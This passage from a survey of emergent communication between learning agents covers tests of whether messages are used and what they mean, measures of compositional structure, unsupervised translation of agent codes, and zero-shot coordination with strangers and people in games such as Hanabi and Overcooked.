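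These teams differ in their training as well as their written messages. Bae and colleagues also train the receivers to reconstruct the state, and removing one part of that training lowered the average win rate from 82.9% to 66.5%. They report that the language model's messages still did better than other designs when all used the same training. The approach works only if someone can describe each observation in words, and they leave images for future work.

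Its aim of helping every agent reconstruct the whole state also differs from the aim that Chauhan and Bera's theorem supports. Each message held 14 numbers, which left room for information the receivers might not need. On a 2-bit channel, a protocol with the same aim could use its bits on details that don't affect what the receiver should do.

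## Tests of whether messages are used and what they mean

An outsider studying a learned protocol has only the trained networks and a record of what the agents saw, sent and did, with no written table or program to read. The outsider has to work out whether the messages change what the receivers do, and then what the messages are about. Agents can send messages that look informative but have no effect. They can also succeed with messages that have little to do with the concepts a person would look for.

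### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, give formal definitions of positive signalling and positive listening, the two behaviours that Eccles and colleagues encouraged with added losses. An agent shows positive signalling if

$$\bar m\not\perp\bar o\quad\text{or}\quad\bar m\not\perp\bar a ,$$

where $\bar m$, $\bar o$ and $\bar a$ are the agent's messages, observations and actions over a whole episode, and $\not\perp$ means that two quantities are statistically dependent. An agent shows positive listening if there is at least one message $m$ from another agent for which

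$$\big\lVert\pi(o,\mathbf 0)-\pi(o,m)\big\rVert_\tau>0 .$$

Here $\pi(o,m)$ is the listener's policy when it observes $o$ and receives $m$, and $\mathbf 0$ is a vector of zeros in place of a message. The double bars denote the distance between the trajectories the policy produces in the two cases.

Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that most agents with a channel meet these definitions to some degree, so in practice researchers measure how strongly agents meet them. They surveyed the measures then in use and found that most concerned only signalling.

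### Messages that predict actions but change nothing

In a matrix game, two agents each choose an action, and each has a table that gives its payoff for every combination of actions. Lowe and colleagues let the agents exchange messages before acting. Both agents could see both tables, and their interests only partly overlapped.

With the same payoffs in every round, the agents didn't learn to signal. With new random payoffs in each round, their messages began to predict their own next actions. Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency,

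$$SC=\sum_a\sum_m p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)},$$

which is zero if an agent's message $m$ gives no information about its next action $a$. It was about 0.2 in the smallest games, against 0.001 for random messages. A chart of the policies also made it look as if one agent was announcing its moves.

The team then repeated the training under different conditions. The table gives speaker consistency for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

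| Condition | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| A random message always replaces the real one | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training for the part of the network that picks messages | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second condition, messages never reached the other agent, so announcing a move could not have increased the sender's reward. The messages still predicted the sender's actions just as well. The correlation must therefore have another source, and the last two rows suggest that the source is the design of the network.

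Each agent used the same hidden layers for messages and actions, followed by separate output layers for the two. As an agent learns to choose good actions, its hidden layers learn to separate situations that call for action 1 from those that call for action 2. Suppose one hidden unit outputs a large number in the first kind of situation and a small number in the second. The message layer receives the same number. Even if that layer's weights are random, the agent will often send one message when the number is large and another when it is small.

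The receivers mostly ignored the messages. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. This happened because the messages added little to the information in the payoff tables. A separate network could predict an agent's action from the tables about as well without that agent's message as with it.

Lowe and colleagues expect that this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share hidden layers, as they often do, though they don't claim that it is common. It is not a danger in the guide and driver's game, because the driver has no other information about the goal. If the driver scores well above 1/4, it must be using the symbols.

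### Swapping one symbol

The most direct test of listening is to change a message and see what happens. Lowe and colleagues call their version the causal influence of communication. For the guide and the driver it could work like this:

1. Stop a trial just before the driver moves, and save its whole input, including the symbol it received, say A.
2. Replace A with B, C and D in turn, and leave everything else as it was.
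3. Each time, read off from the driver's network how likely it is to choose each sector.
4. Calculate how much information the symbol gives about the choice, and average the result over many trials.

Suppose that A makes the driver go north with probability 0.85 and to each other sector with probability 0.05, and that B, C and D do the same for east, south and west. If all four symbols have equal weight, the influence is

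$$\log_2 4-H(0.85,\,0.05,\,0.05,\,0.05)\approx 2-0.85=1.15\ \text{bits},$$

where $H$ is entropy. A driver that ignored the symbols would score 0, and one that always followed them would score 2.

Lowe and colleagues' algorithm weights each symbol by how likely the sender is to use it in that situation. A well-trained guide always sends A when the goal is in the north, so A would get all the weight, leaving no other symbol to compare it with. The formula would then give zero even for a driver that follows every message, which is why the example uses equal weights.

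The measure also covers only the receiver's next action, although a message may matter several steps later. Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a sample of messages and following the agents for longer. A message can also have a large influence without being helpful, since a driver that reliably goes the wrong way on each symbol would also score 2 bits.

### What other tests can establish

Attention maps, such as those in *TarMAC*, show at most that a receiver could have used a message, because later layers of its network may still discard it.

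The correlation between one agent's messages and another's actions can be zero when the second agent uses the messages, and high when it ignores them. Suppose there are only two sectors, east and west, and the driver starts each trial facing north or south at random. If A means east, a driver that follows it turns right when facing north and left when facing south. Over many trials, left and right turns follow A equally often, so the correlation is zero. Conversely, if both agents respond to the weather, a symbol and an action can always coincide even though the driver ignores the symbol. Such a correlation is therefore not sufficient evidence of listening when both agents observe the same thing, although Lowe and colleagues treat it as sufficient.

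Researchers also often switch off the channel after training and treat a drop in the score as evidence of communication. Lowe and colleagues object that networks tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a row of zeros may lower the score even if the receiver never relied on the messages. They recommend comparing the team with a second one trained without a channel. Lazaridou and Baroni add that the channel gives the network extra capacity, which may help the agents learn even if they don't communicate. Training a team with scrambled messages deals with both problems, because the network keeps its size and the receiver gets familiar kinds of input. In the smallest matrix games, agents with scrambled messages earned 1.42 per round and agents with real ones earned 1.43.

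### When messages matter only some of the time

Swapped messages can also show when agents rely on each other. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on two video games. In one, a version of Pong, two players had to keep two balls from getting past them, and neither could see the other. One player could often reach both balls alone, so communication was only sometimes necessary. The agents' reward levelled off at about 25 without a communication channel and rose above 100 with one.

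At each step, Wolff and colleagues tried every possible message and recorded the largest change in the receiver's action probabilities. The change was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. They then replaced messages with noise at selected steps and measured how long the game lasted.

| Where noise replaced the messages (one-symbol messages) | Average length of a game of Pong |
|---|---|
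| Nowhere | 844.0 |
| Only where swapping had little effect | 803.1 |
| Only where swapping had a larger effect | 443.9 |
| Everywhere | 460.4 |

Adding noise only at the sensitive steps hurt performance about as much as adding it at every step, so the swapping test had found nearly all the moments when messages mattered. The test was easier because these agents had no memory, so a message could affect only the receiver's next output. The agents relied on messages only at certain moments, even though sending them carried no penalty, and an average over a whole game would have hidden this pattern.

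Wolff and colleagues investigated what the messages were about using probes, small separate networks trained to predict a chosen fact from the messages. They guessed that the Pong players were sending each other their positions. A probe given only the messages identified the higher player in 68% to 72% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. In the other game, in which the agents collected targets, a probe predicted which target each agent would approach with 66% to 79% accuracy.

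Probes that also had one agent's observations did much better, at 88% to 96% across the two games. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the players may combine the message with what they see. But the observations alone may reveal part of the answer, and a probe given only the observations would have shown how much. A probe can also only test a guess that someone has already made. If the players were reporting their speed, a probe for position might still do fairly well because the two are related.

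### Codes built from parts

A message is much easier to decode if its parts have stable meanings. In a compositional code, one symbol might mean "red" and another "square", whatever other symbols appear with them. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) reported that agents in a simulated world developed a simple code of this kind, with a vocabulary and a syntax. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) found that such results depend heavily on how the designers restrict the agents.

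In Kottur and colleagues' game, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. A questioner, who can't see the object, has to name two of its attributes, such as its colour and shape. The answerer doesn't know which two. The two agents exchange single symbols for two rounds. The researchers trained the agents with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

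| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | under half |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

All three teams reached 100% on the training objects. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a separate pair of symbols for each object, a code that failed on new objects. The second team had just enough answer symbols to give each colour, shape and style its own, but didn't use them that way. The questioner put the whole task into its first symbol, and the answerer's second symbol changed meaning depending on the answerer's first.

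Only the third team learned a compositional code. The questioner used one symbol to ask for colour, one for shape and one for style, and the answerer's replies had the same meaning in both rounds.

Counting the possible answers explains why the restrictions had this effect, assuming the questioner uses a fixed pair of questions for each task. Two answers with four possible symbols each give 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are combinations of values for two attributes. If the questioner asks X when it needs colour and shape, there is no room for information about style, so the answer to X can depend only on colour and shape. If it also asks X when it needs colour and style, the answer cannot depend on shape either, so it must depend on colour alone.

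The reward favoured a compositional code here only because the designers had ruled out the other ways of getting a full score.

Researchers have since tried many other restrictions. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) review about ten years of this work. They conclude that compositional codes clearly require a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings, and that resetting the receiver from time to time helps, perhaps because the sender then needs a code that a beginner can learn quickly. They also caution that most of the experiments used small networks and simple environments.

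### Success with pictures of nothing

Even a code with one symbol per message may be unrelated to the objects in view. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated a referential game using 100 symbols and photographs of two different things, such as a dog and a car. In one version, both agents see the same photographs. In the other, they see different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, which should encourage them to communicate about the kinds.

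Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on identical photographs still picked the right target 95% of the time, and agents trained on different photographs did so 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The second group did slightly better on noise than on new photographs from their own game (83%).

Bouchacourt and Baroni also examined the agents' internal representations by comparing which images each network treated as similar. In the version with identical photographs, the sender's and receiver's similarity judgments had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with similarity in the original image features. For example, the sender represented two avocados as dissimilar although their original features were similar, and it represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical.

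The symbols seem to have expressed comparisons between the two images. With noise, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs when the other image became the target. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents could solve the original game with as few as two symbols by comparing, say, the brightness of a patch in each picture. Someone who listed the photographs that went with each symbol might still find a few symbols that went mostly with animals, and wrongly conclude that they meant "animal".

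### Long messages for common things

People use short words for common things, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether agents do the same and found that the most common inputs had the longest messages. A speaker had to identify one of 1,000 inputs, some of them far more common than others, with a message of up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each input came up. The best possible code would have averaged 2.3 symbols, and the thousand most common English words average 3.7 letters when weighted the same way.

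Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Even before training, listener networks responded more distinctly to trained speakers' long messages than to shorter codes, so long messages were easier to tell apart. Speakers were not penalized for length, so training did not push them towards shorter messages. When the team added a penalty for each symbol, the average length fell to 7.2 and common inputs got shorter messages, although fewer training runs succeeded. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that later simulations also reproduced the human pattern by building in a bias towards efficiency.

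Someone decoding the messages would therefore be wrong to assume that short ones stand for common things. The agents are economical in another respect, however. Lazaridou and Baroni note that agents tend to draw no more distinctions than the task requires, which fits the results with noise.

### Measuring structure

The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar meanings have similar messages. For every pair of inputs, one counts the attributes that differ and the number of single-symbol edits that turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two:

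$$\text{topsim}=\rho\big(d_{\text{meaning}}(i,j),\;d_{\text{message}}(i,j)\big).$$

Here are two codes for four objects.

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | AC | AD | BC | BD | 1 |
| Second code | AC | BD | AD | BC | −0.5 |

In the first code, A means red, B means blue, C means circle and D means square. The second code uses the same four messages, but none of its symbols has a stable meaning.

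Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, use miniature languages to show the limits of this measure. In one, the first two symbols together always give the first attribute and the third symbol gives the second. This language is perfectly regular but scores only 0.82, because changing one attribute may change one symbol or two. Two other languages both score 0.75, though one relies mainly on the position of its symbols and the other on which symbols occur, regardless of order. Bailey and colleagues add that the measure has trouble with synonyms and free word order, both common in human languages.

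Chaabouni and colleagues therefore also use a measure of whether each position in a message is about a single attribute:

$$\text{posdis}=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a^j_1)-I(s_j;a^j_2)}{H(s_j)} .$$

$L$ is the length of the message, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $I$ is the information that this symbol gives about an attribute. The symbol gives the most information about attribute $a^j_1$ and the second most about $a^j_2$. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) notes that this measure assumes a fixed order, while a companion measure based on symbol counts does not.

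Someone has to list the attributes before any of these measures can be computed. If the agents were comparing brightness, a score based on colour and shape could be low even for a very orderly code. The measures also use only the sender's behaviour, so they can't show that a receiver uses the structure. Renaming the symbols throughout a code leaves topographic similarity unchanged, so a code can score 1 and still be unreadable to anyone who hasn't been told what each symbol means.

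### Handling new cases without readable structure

People can talk about a blue circle after learning about blue triangles and red circles because language is compositional, so one might expect a code that works for new combinations to be compositional too. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by training agents to describe inputs with two to four attributes, holding back a tenth of the combinations. With enough variety in training, agents described the new combinations almost perfectly. This suggests that some earlier failures, possibly including those Kottur and colleagues found with 64 objects, were due more to the small number of inputs than to the agents.

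But the agents did not need compositional codes to handle new combinations. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with any of the three measures in only 4 of 141 settings. Among codes with over 98% accuracy in one large setting, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. However, 90% of the codes that scored above 0.5 for position handled new combinations well.

Chaabouni and colleagues applied a version of the swapping test to parts of messages by shuffling symbols between messages in two of the successful codes. Each message had three symbols and described two attributes with 100 values each. In the more orderly code, the receiver identified the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol helped to resolve the remaining cases. In the other code, the receiver identified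 neither attribute more than 8% of the time from any single symbol. Both codes worked for more than 99% of new combinations, so an observer could not have told from performance alone which one was easier to decode.

Compositional codes did have one advantage, in that new receivers usually learned them faster. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by keeping a sender fixed and training a new receiver. In the large setting, the correlation between compositionality and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.35 for a different kind of network. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) uses hand-made codes to dispute that this link holds in general.

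### Translating messages into English

Researchers have also tried to translate messages whole. Earlier attempts relied on examples that paired agents' messages with English. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, did without them. Their agents played a referential game with photographs, in which the sender described the target in six symbols from a set of 64 and the receiver picked it out from ten candidates. The translation then took three steps:

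1. Levy and colleagues started with a language model trained on a large amount of English.
2. They trained it further on the agents' recorded messages, so that it represented both languages in one common space.
3. They had it translate back and forth between messages and English captions and repair damaged sentences, without telling it which caption belonged to which message.

They scored the results against captions people had written for the same photographs, using BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. The best of four versions of the game reached 9.2 and the worst 6.1, while messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Chinese captions scored 5.7 with the same method, but there were far fewer of them to learn from, so this doesn't show that the agents' codes are easier to translate than Chinese.

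A second measure, the CLIP score, uses a network trained on images and text to rate how well a sentence fits a picture. The best translations averaged 0.19, compared with 0.15 for untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for human captions, so they closed a little under a third of the gap between the two. The translations often got the main subject right but added things that weren't in the picture, such as a mouse.

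These results show that the messages contain information related to what is in the photographs, but not that they mean what the translations say. The translation system learned its English from captions, so it produces sentences about objects whatever the messages encode. If a symbol stood for a patch of yellow against green, and most such pictures showed giraffes, the translation would probably mention a giraffe. Levy and colleagues suspect that some of their agents relied on features like angle, background and object size.

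As a better test for future work, they propose translating a message into English and back, then checking how well the receiver evaluates the result. Like the swapping test, this would judge the translation by its effect on the agent that uses the code rather than by its resemblance to human captions.

### Decoding one team and having a readable protocol

With enough access, people can often decode a good part of what a trained team sends, though the work this takes depends on the code. A complete dictionary for Kottur and colleagues' third team needs three questions and twelve answers. A dictionary for their first team needs an entry for every object, and those entries don't help decode messages about a new object.

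Such a dictionary also applies to only one team. Levy and colleagues trained several teams on the same game and found that a picture whose message translated well for one team was no more likely than any other picture to translate well for another team. The probes would have the same limit. Another pair of Pong players might use the same symbols differently, as Chauhan and Bera's separately trained teams did, and someone would then have to record their games and train a new probe.

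A protocol that people fix in advance covers situations nobody has recorded, whereas a decoder has been shown to work only on cases like those used to build it. At 70% accuracy, it misreads three messages in ten. If the agents continue to train, the decoder may also become outdated without any sign in the team's score.

An observer can understand a message without knowing what the receiver does with it. Even in Chauhan and Bera's designed teams, an observer who read every symbol correctly would have had to replace one with another to find out how the receiver would react.

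## Pairing agents with strangers and with people

While swapping a symbol shows how a driver treats messages from the guide it trained with, swapping the guide shows how much of the pair's success depends on conventions that only the two of them share. Researchers use such swaps to look for training methods that produce agents able to work with unfamiliar partners, including people, without training with them first. They call this goal zero-shot coordination.

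### What self-play scores leave out

In self-play, an arbitrary code scores as well as one that a stranger could follow. Cross-play, in which pairs exchange partners, exposes the difference. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both ways of making the exchange. For two guide-and-driver pairs, this gives

$$XP=\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_G^{1},\pi_D^{2})+J(\pi_G^{2},\pi_D^{1})\big],$$

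where the raised numbers show which pair an agent comes from. A large gap between self-play and cross-play means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

As the relabelling argument implies, two pairs that have each learned one of the 24 perfect codes at random average only 1/4 in cross-play, because their guides use the same symbol for any given sector with probability 1/4.

Results vary widely around that average. Of the 24 codes that the second pair might have learned, 9 match the first pair's code in no sector, 8 match it in one, 6 in two and 1 in all four. A researcher who trained only two pairs could therefore see a score of 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1. Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, so they trained eight pairs for each version of their method. The drop from 0.980 to 0.144 in Chauhan and Bera's vehicle task is averaged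 over 600 pairings, which makes it much more reliable evidence than a single exchange would have been.

### Training with a relabelled partner

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) keep the reward and change the partner. Their method, Other-Play, needs a list $\Phi$ of the task's symmetries, the relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave the task unchanged. Training then works as follows:

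1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent.
2. Each agent observes and acts in its own relabelled version of the task.
3. The learning rule updates the policies from the ordinary reward.

The agents are in effect maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

the average reward with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. A strategy that depends on one particular label pays only when the shuffled labels happen to match.

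Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1.0 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1.0 with their own partner. Two strangers who each favour one of the nine match only one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. Relabelling can swap the nine levers with one another but not with the tenth, because its reward is different. Other-Play agents therefore choose the tenth lever and earn 0.9 with both strangers and their own partners.

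Other-Play can't rescue the guide and the driver, however. If the driver's symbols are reshuffled at random, its response to any symbol is, on average, its mean response to all four, and the expected score is

$$\tfrac14\sum_g\sum_m\pi_G(m\mid g)\Big[\tfrac14\sum_{m'}\pi_D(g\mid m')\Big]=\tfrac14 .$$

Every pair of policies scores 1/4, so the agents have no reason to signal. Other-Play helps when the task offers an option that doesn't depend on labels, even if that option lowers the reward. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game of this kind. A sender sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off at no loss, give up 3 points to show the receiver the animal, or quit for a reward of 1. The receiver can also quit for 1, or guess the animal for +10 if right and −10 if wrong. The two possible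 light codes each earn 10 in self-play but −10 with each other, so strangers who use them average 0. Showing the animal always earns 7, and Other-Play favours it.

### Agreeing on a code with a stranger

Strangers can still use arbitrary symbols if they have time to settle what the symbols mean. The task in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) includes time for this. A teacher and a student first see the same three numbers, one at a time, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. The teacher then sees one of the numbers again, hidden from the student, and sends a symbol. The student must name the number.

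Agents trained in the ordinary way were 100% accurate with their own partners but only 39% accurate with strangers, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They had settled on a code during training and didn't use the first three rounds to agree on one with a stranger.

Cope and Schoots then used a form of Other-Play, randomly shuffling the channel's symbols once at the start of each episode. A fixed code no longer worked, so the student had to learn what each symbol meant from the first three rounds. Accuracy with strangers rose to 96%. When they shuffled only two of the five symbols, the improvement was smaller and varied a lot between pairs. Training took longer the more symbols they shuffled.

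Their other method replaces individual symbols at random during an episode. With a replacement rate of 30%, accuracy with strangers was 98%, and the teacher also learned to adapt when the channel changed its code. But this method needed extra training losses applied to the messages themselves, so it isn't reward-only training. When the channel replaced every symbol, accuracy fell to 49%, because the teacher no longer had to learn to send different symbols for different numbers.

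Both methods benefited from a differentiable channel, as in DIAL. The task also cleanly separates teaching from testing, but a rescue team might have no safe time to practise its signals.

### Hanabi with other bots and with people

The standard test of these methods is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends after three mistakes. A player can use a turn and one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Swapping colours doesn't change the game, so Hu and colleagues used colour relabellings for Other-Play.

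The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The starting point was SAD, a strong self-play method. Some agents also learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable, which gave them feedback besides the game score.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
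| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points and the cross-play scores by almost 20. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed codes that depend on a particular colour, but some agents still developed others, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Exchanging colours doesn't affect that convention, so Other-Play with colours alone can't prevent it. This may be why card prediction helped, since it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards.

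Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with their best Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot, though they kept the points they had already scored. On the same decks, the Other-Play bot did better in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in 2 and lost in 3. The gap is probably real, but the self-play bot came from an earlier project, so other differences in training may have contributed to it.

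That self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values, so cross-play among near-identical agents may be a poor guide to how an agent will do with people. Wolski and colleagues tested whether Other-Play depends on details of the code that independent programmers would write differently. They trained 22 versions in Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Small programming differences barely affected scores, but the researchers tested only one game and assumed that all the programmers had chosen Other-Play and the same symmetries.

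### Who supplies the symmetries

Other-Play requires the designer to know which relabellings leave the task unchanged. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a program might discover these relabellings. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive cross-play scores by training all the levels at the same time.

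*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling. Forkel and colleagues note that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the method may miss some.

Even with a complete list, several incompatible strategies can be equally good under Other-Play, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). Suppose the lever game had a second special lever, which paid 0.45 twice. No relabelling exchanges it with the lever that pays 0.9 once, and either is optimal under Other-Play, but two strangers who chose different ones would get nothing. Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as originally stated. They conclude that the original statement was flawed, because researchers had wanted to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

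Forkel and colleagues do without the list. They give agents a much larger bonus than usual for acting randomly, and after training make them always choose their most likely action. The bonus had made it harder for Eccles and colleagues' agents to start a code, but here that effect is useful, because an accidental link between a symbol and a meaning fades before the partner can build on it. Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, learning leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the task. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every action in every possible history, which no large network has.

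In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. In the guide and driver's task, a large enough bonus would only keep the symbols meaningless. Hanabi is different because its rules guarantee that a hint about blue cards is true, which gives agents information that doesn't depend on a convention.

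The bonus can also prevent good teamwork. If showing the animal in the cat-and-dog game reduces the reward by 8 instead of 3, it still earns 2, more than the 1 for quitting. But when the bonus is large enough to stop arbitrary codes, the receiver behaves too randomly for the sender to risk losing 8, so the sender quits. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only once the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn the game properly.

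### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They can see the whole kitchen but can't send each other messages, and they need to agree on who does what and which way to walk round a counter.

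The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates people, and the other half to train a second model to stand in for people in tests. They compared agents trained in self-play, agents trained in a small population, and agents that started in self-play and gradually switched to the first human model as their partner. All three types of agent earned the same points for each soup, plus some extra reward for intermediate steps early in training.

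The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves but struggled to match even the simple imitation model when they cooked with the stand-in. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, so when the human model filled the bottom pot, its partner stood waiting for soup from the top one. In another kitchen, they relied on everyone walking in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the route the other cook chose.

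In the test with real people, each of 60 participants cooked with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of the two in the rest. The overall difference between agent types was significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), as was the advantage over self-play (p = 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games, including some in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). People also reduced the gap by learning to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in couldn't do.

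### One partner in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might do better if one agent had to work in many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> solvable kitchens. Their agents trained only in self-play, but in a new kitchen each time, so a habit like "go to the third cell from the left" was useless and the agents had to learn something more general about making soup with someone else.

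Agents trained in a single kitchen, including two types designed to cope with unfamiliar partners, scored 0 when tested in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained in many kitchens coped with both new kitchens and new partners. Further training in one kitchen improved their results in that kitchen but worsened their results in others.

Jha and colleagues also tested their agents with 80 people in two of the hardest original kitchens, which the agents had never encountered. Their agents scored higher than agents trained with a varied population of partners (p < 0.001), even though those agents had trained in the same two kitchens. They scored lower than agents trained by E3T, a method that makes one partner act partly at random and learns to predict what the other will do. But people rated the agents trained in many kitchens as better partners than E3T's, and collided with them least. The agents trained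 in many kitchens may have lost some points by adapting to people who were playing badly.

So self-play doesn't have to produce rigid partners. The reward for soup stayed the same, but varying the kitchen changed which habits earned it. Varying the kitchen only discourages habits that depend on it, though. If a guide and a driver used A for north in every kitchen, moving them to a new one wouldn't discourage that code. Agents from two training runs could also do well together by luck, because both had learned to walk clockwise. To rule this out, Jha and colleagues also paired their agents with ones trained by other methods.

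*OvercookedV2* (2025) criticises the original game as a test of coordination with strangers and introduces harder kitchens, some of which require partners to form a convention as they play. In one of the new kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers, while Other-Play agents scored 122 and 4.

### Partners that play like people

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi bots to stand in for people. They used more than 100,000 two-player games from a website where people follow a shared set of conventions. The bots first learned to imitate the players and then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from human play. They predicted a person's next move 63% of the time, and the person's move was among their two most likely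 choices 82% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues say that only games with real people can fully validate the bots.

Off-belief learning scored highest of the methods tested with these bots, averaging 21.04 points without using any human games. It trains an agent to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which discourages private codes. An agent trained with a model of human play scored 19.41, Other-Play 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. Losing all three lives counted as 0 here, so these scores aren't comparable with those from the board game club.

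In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) add a bot that follows written human conventions more strictly. They also test programs written by coding agents, which are language models that can run and revise the code they write. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi.

| Method | Self-play | Separate runs | Human-like bots | Convention bot |
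|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written from the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by such a program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The randomness bonus made separate runs almost perfectly compatible but did not make the agents better partners for the human-like bots. Human conventions are partly arbitrary too, so agents that avoid private conventions may still not learn the ones people use. The last two methods did much better with the convention bot because someone had described those conventions to the language model. The network in the last row trained in self-play with an added penalty for choosing different moves from the program, so it did not learn from reward alone.

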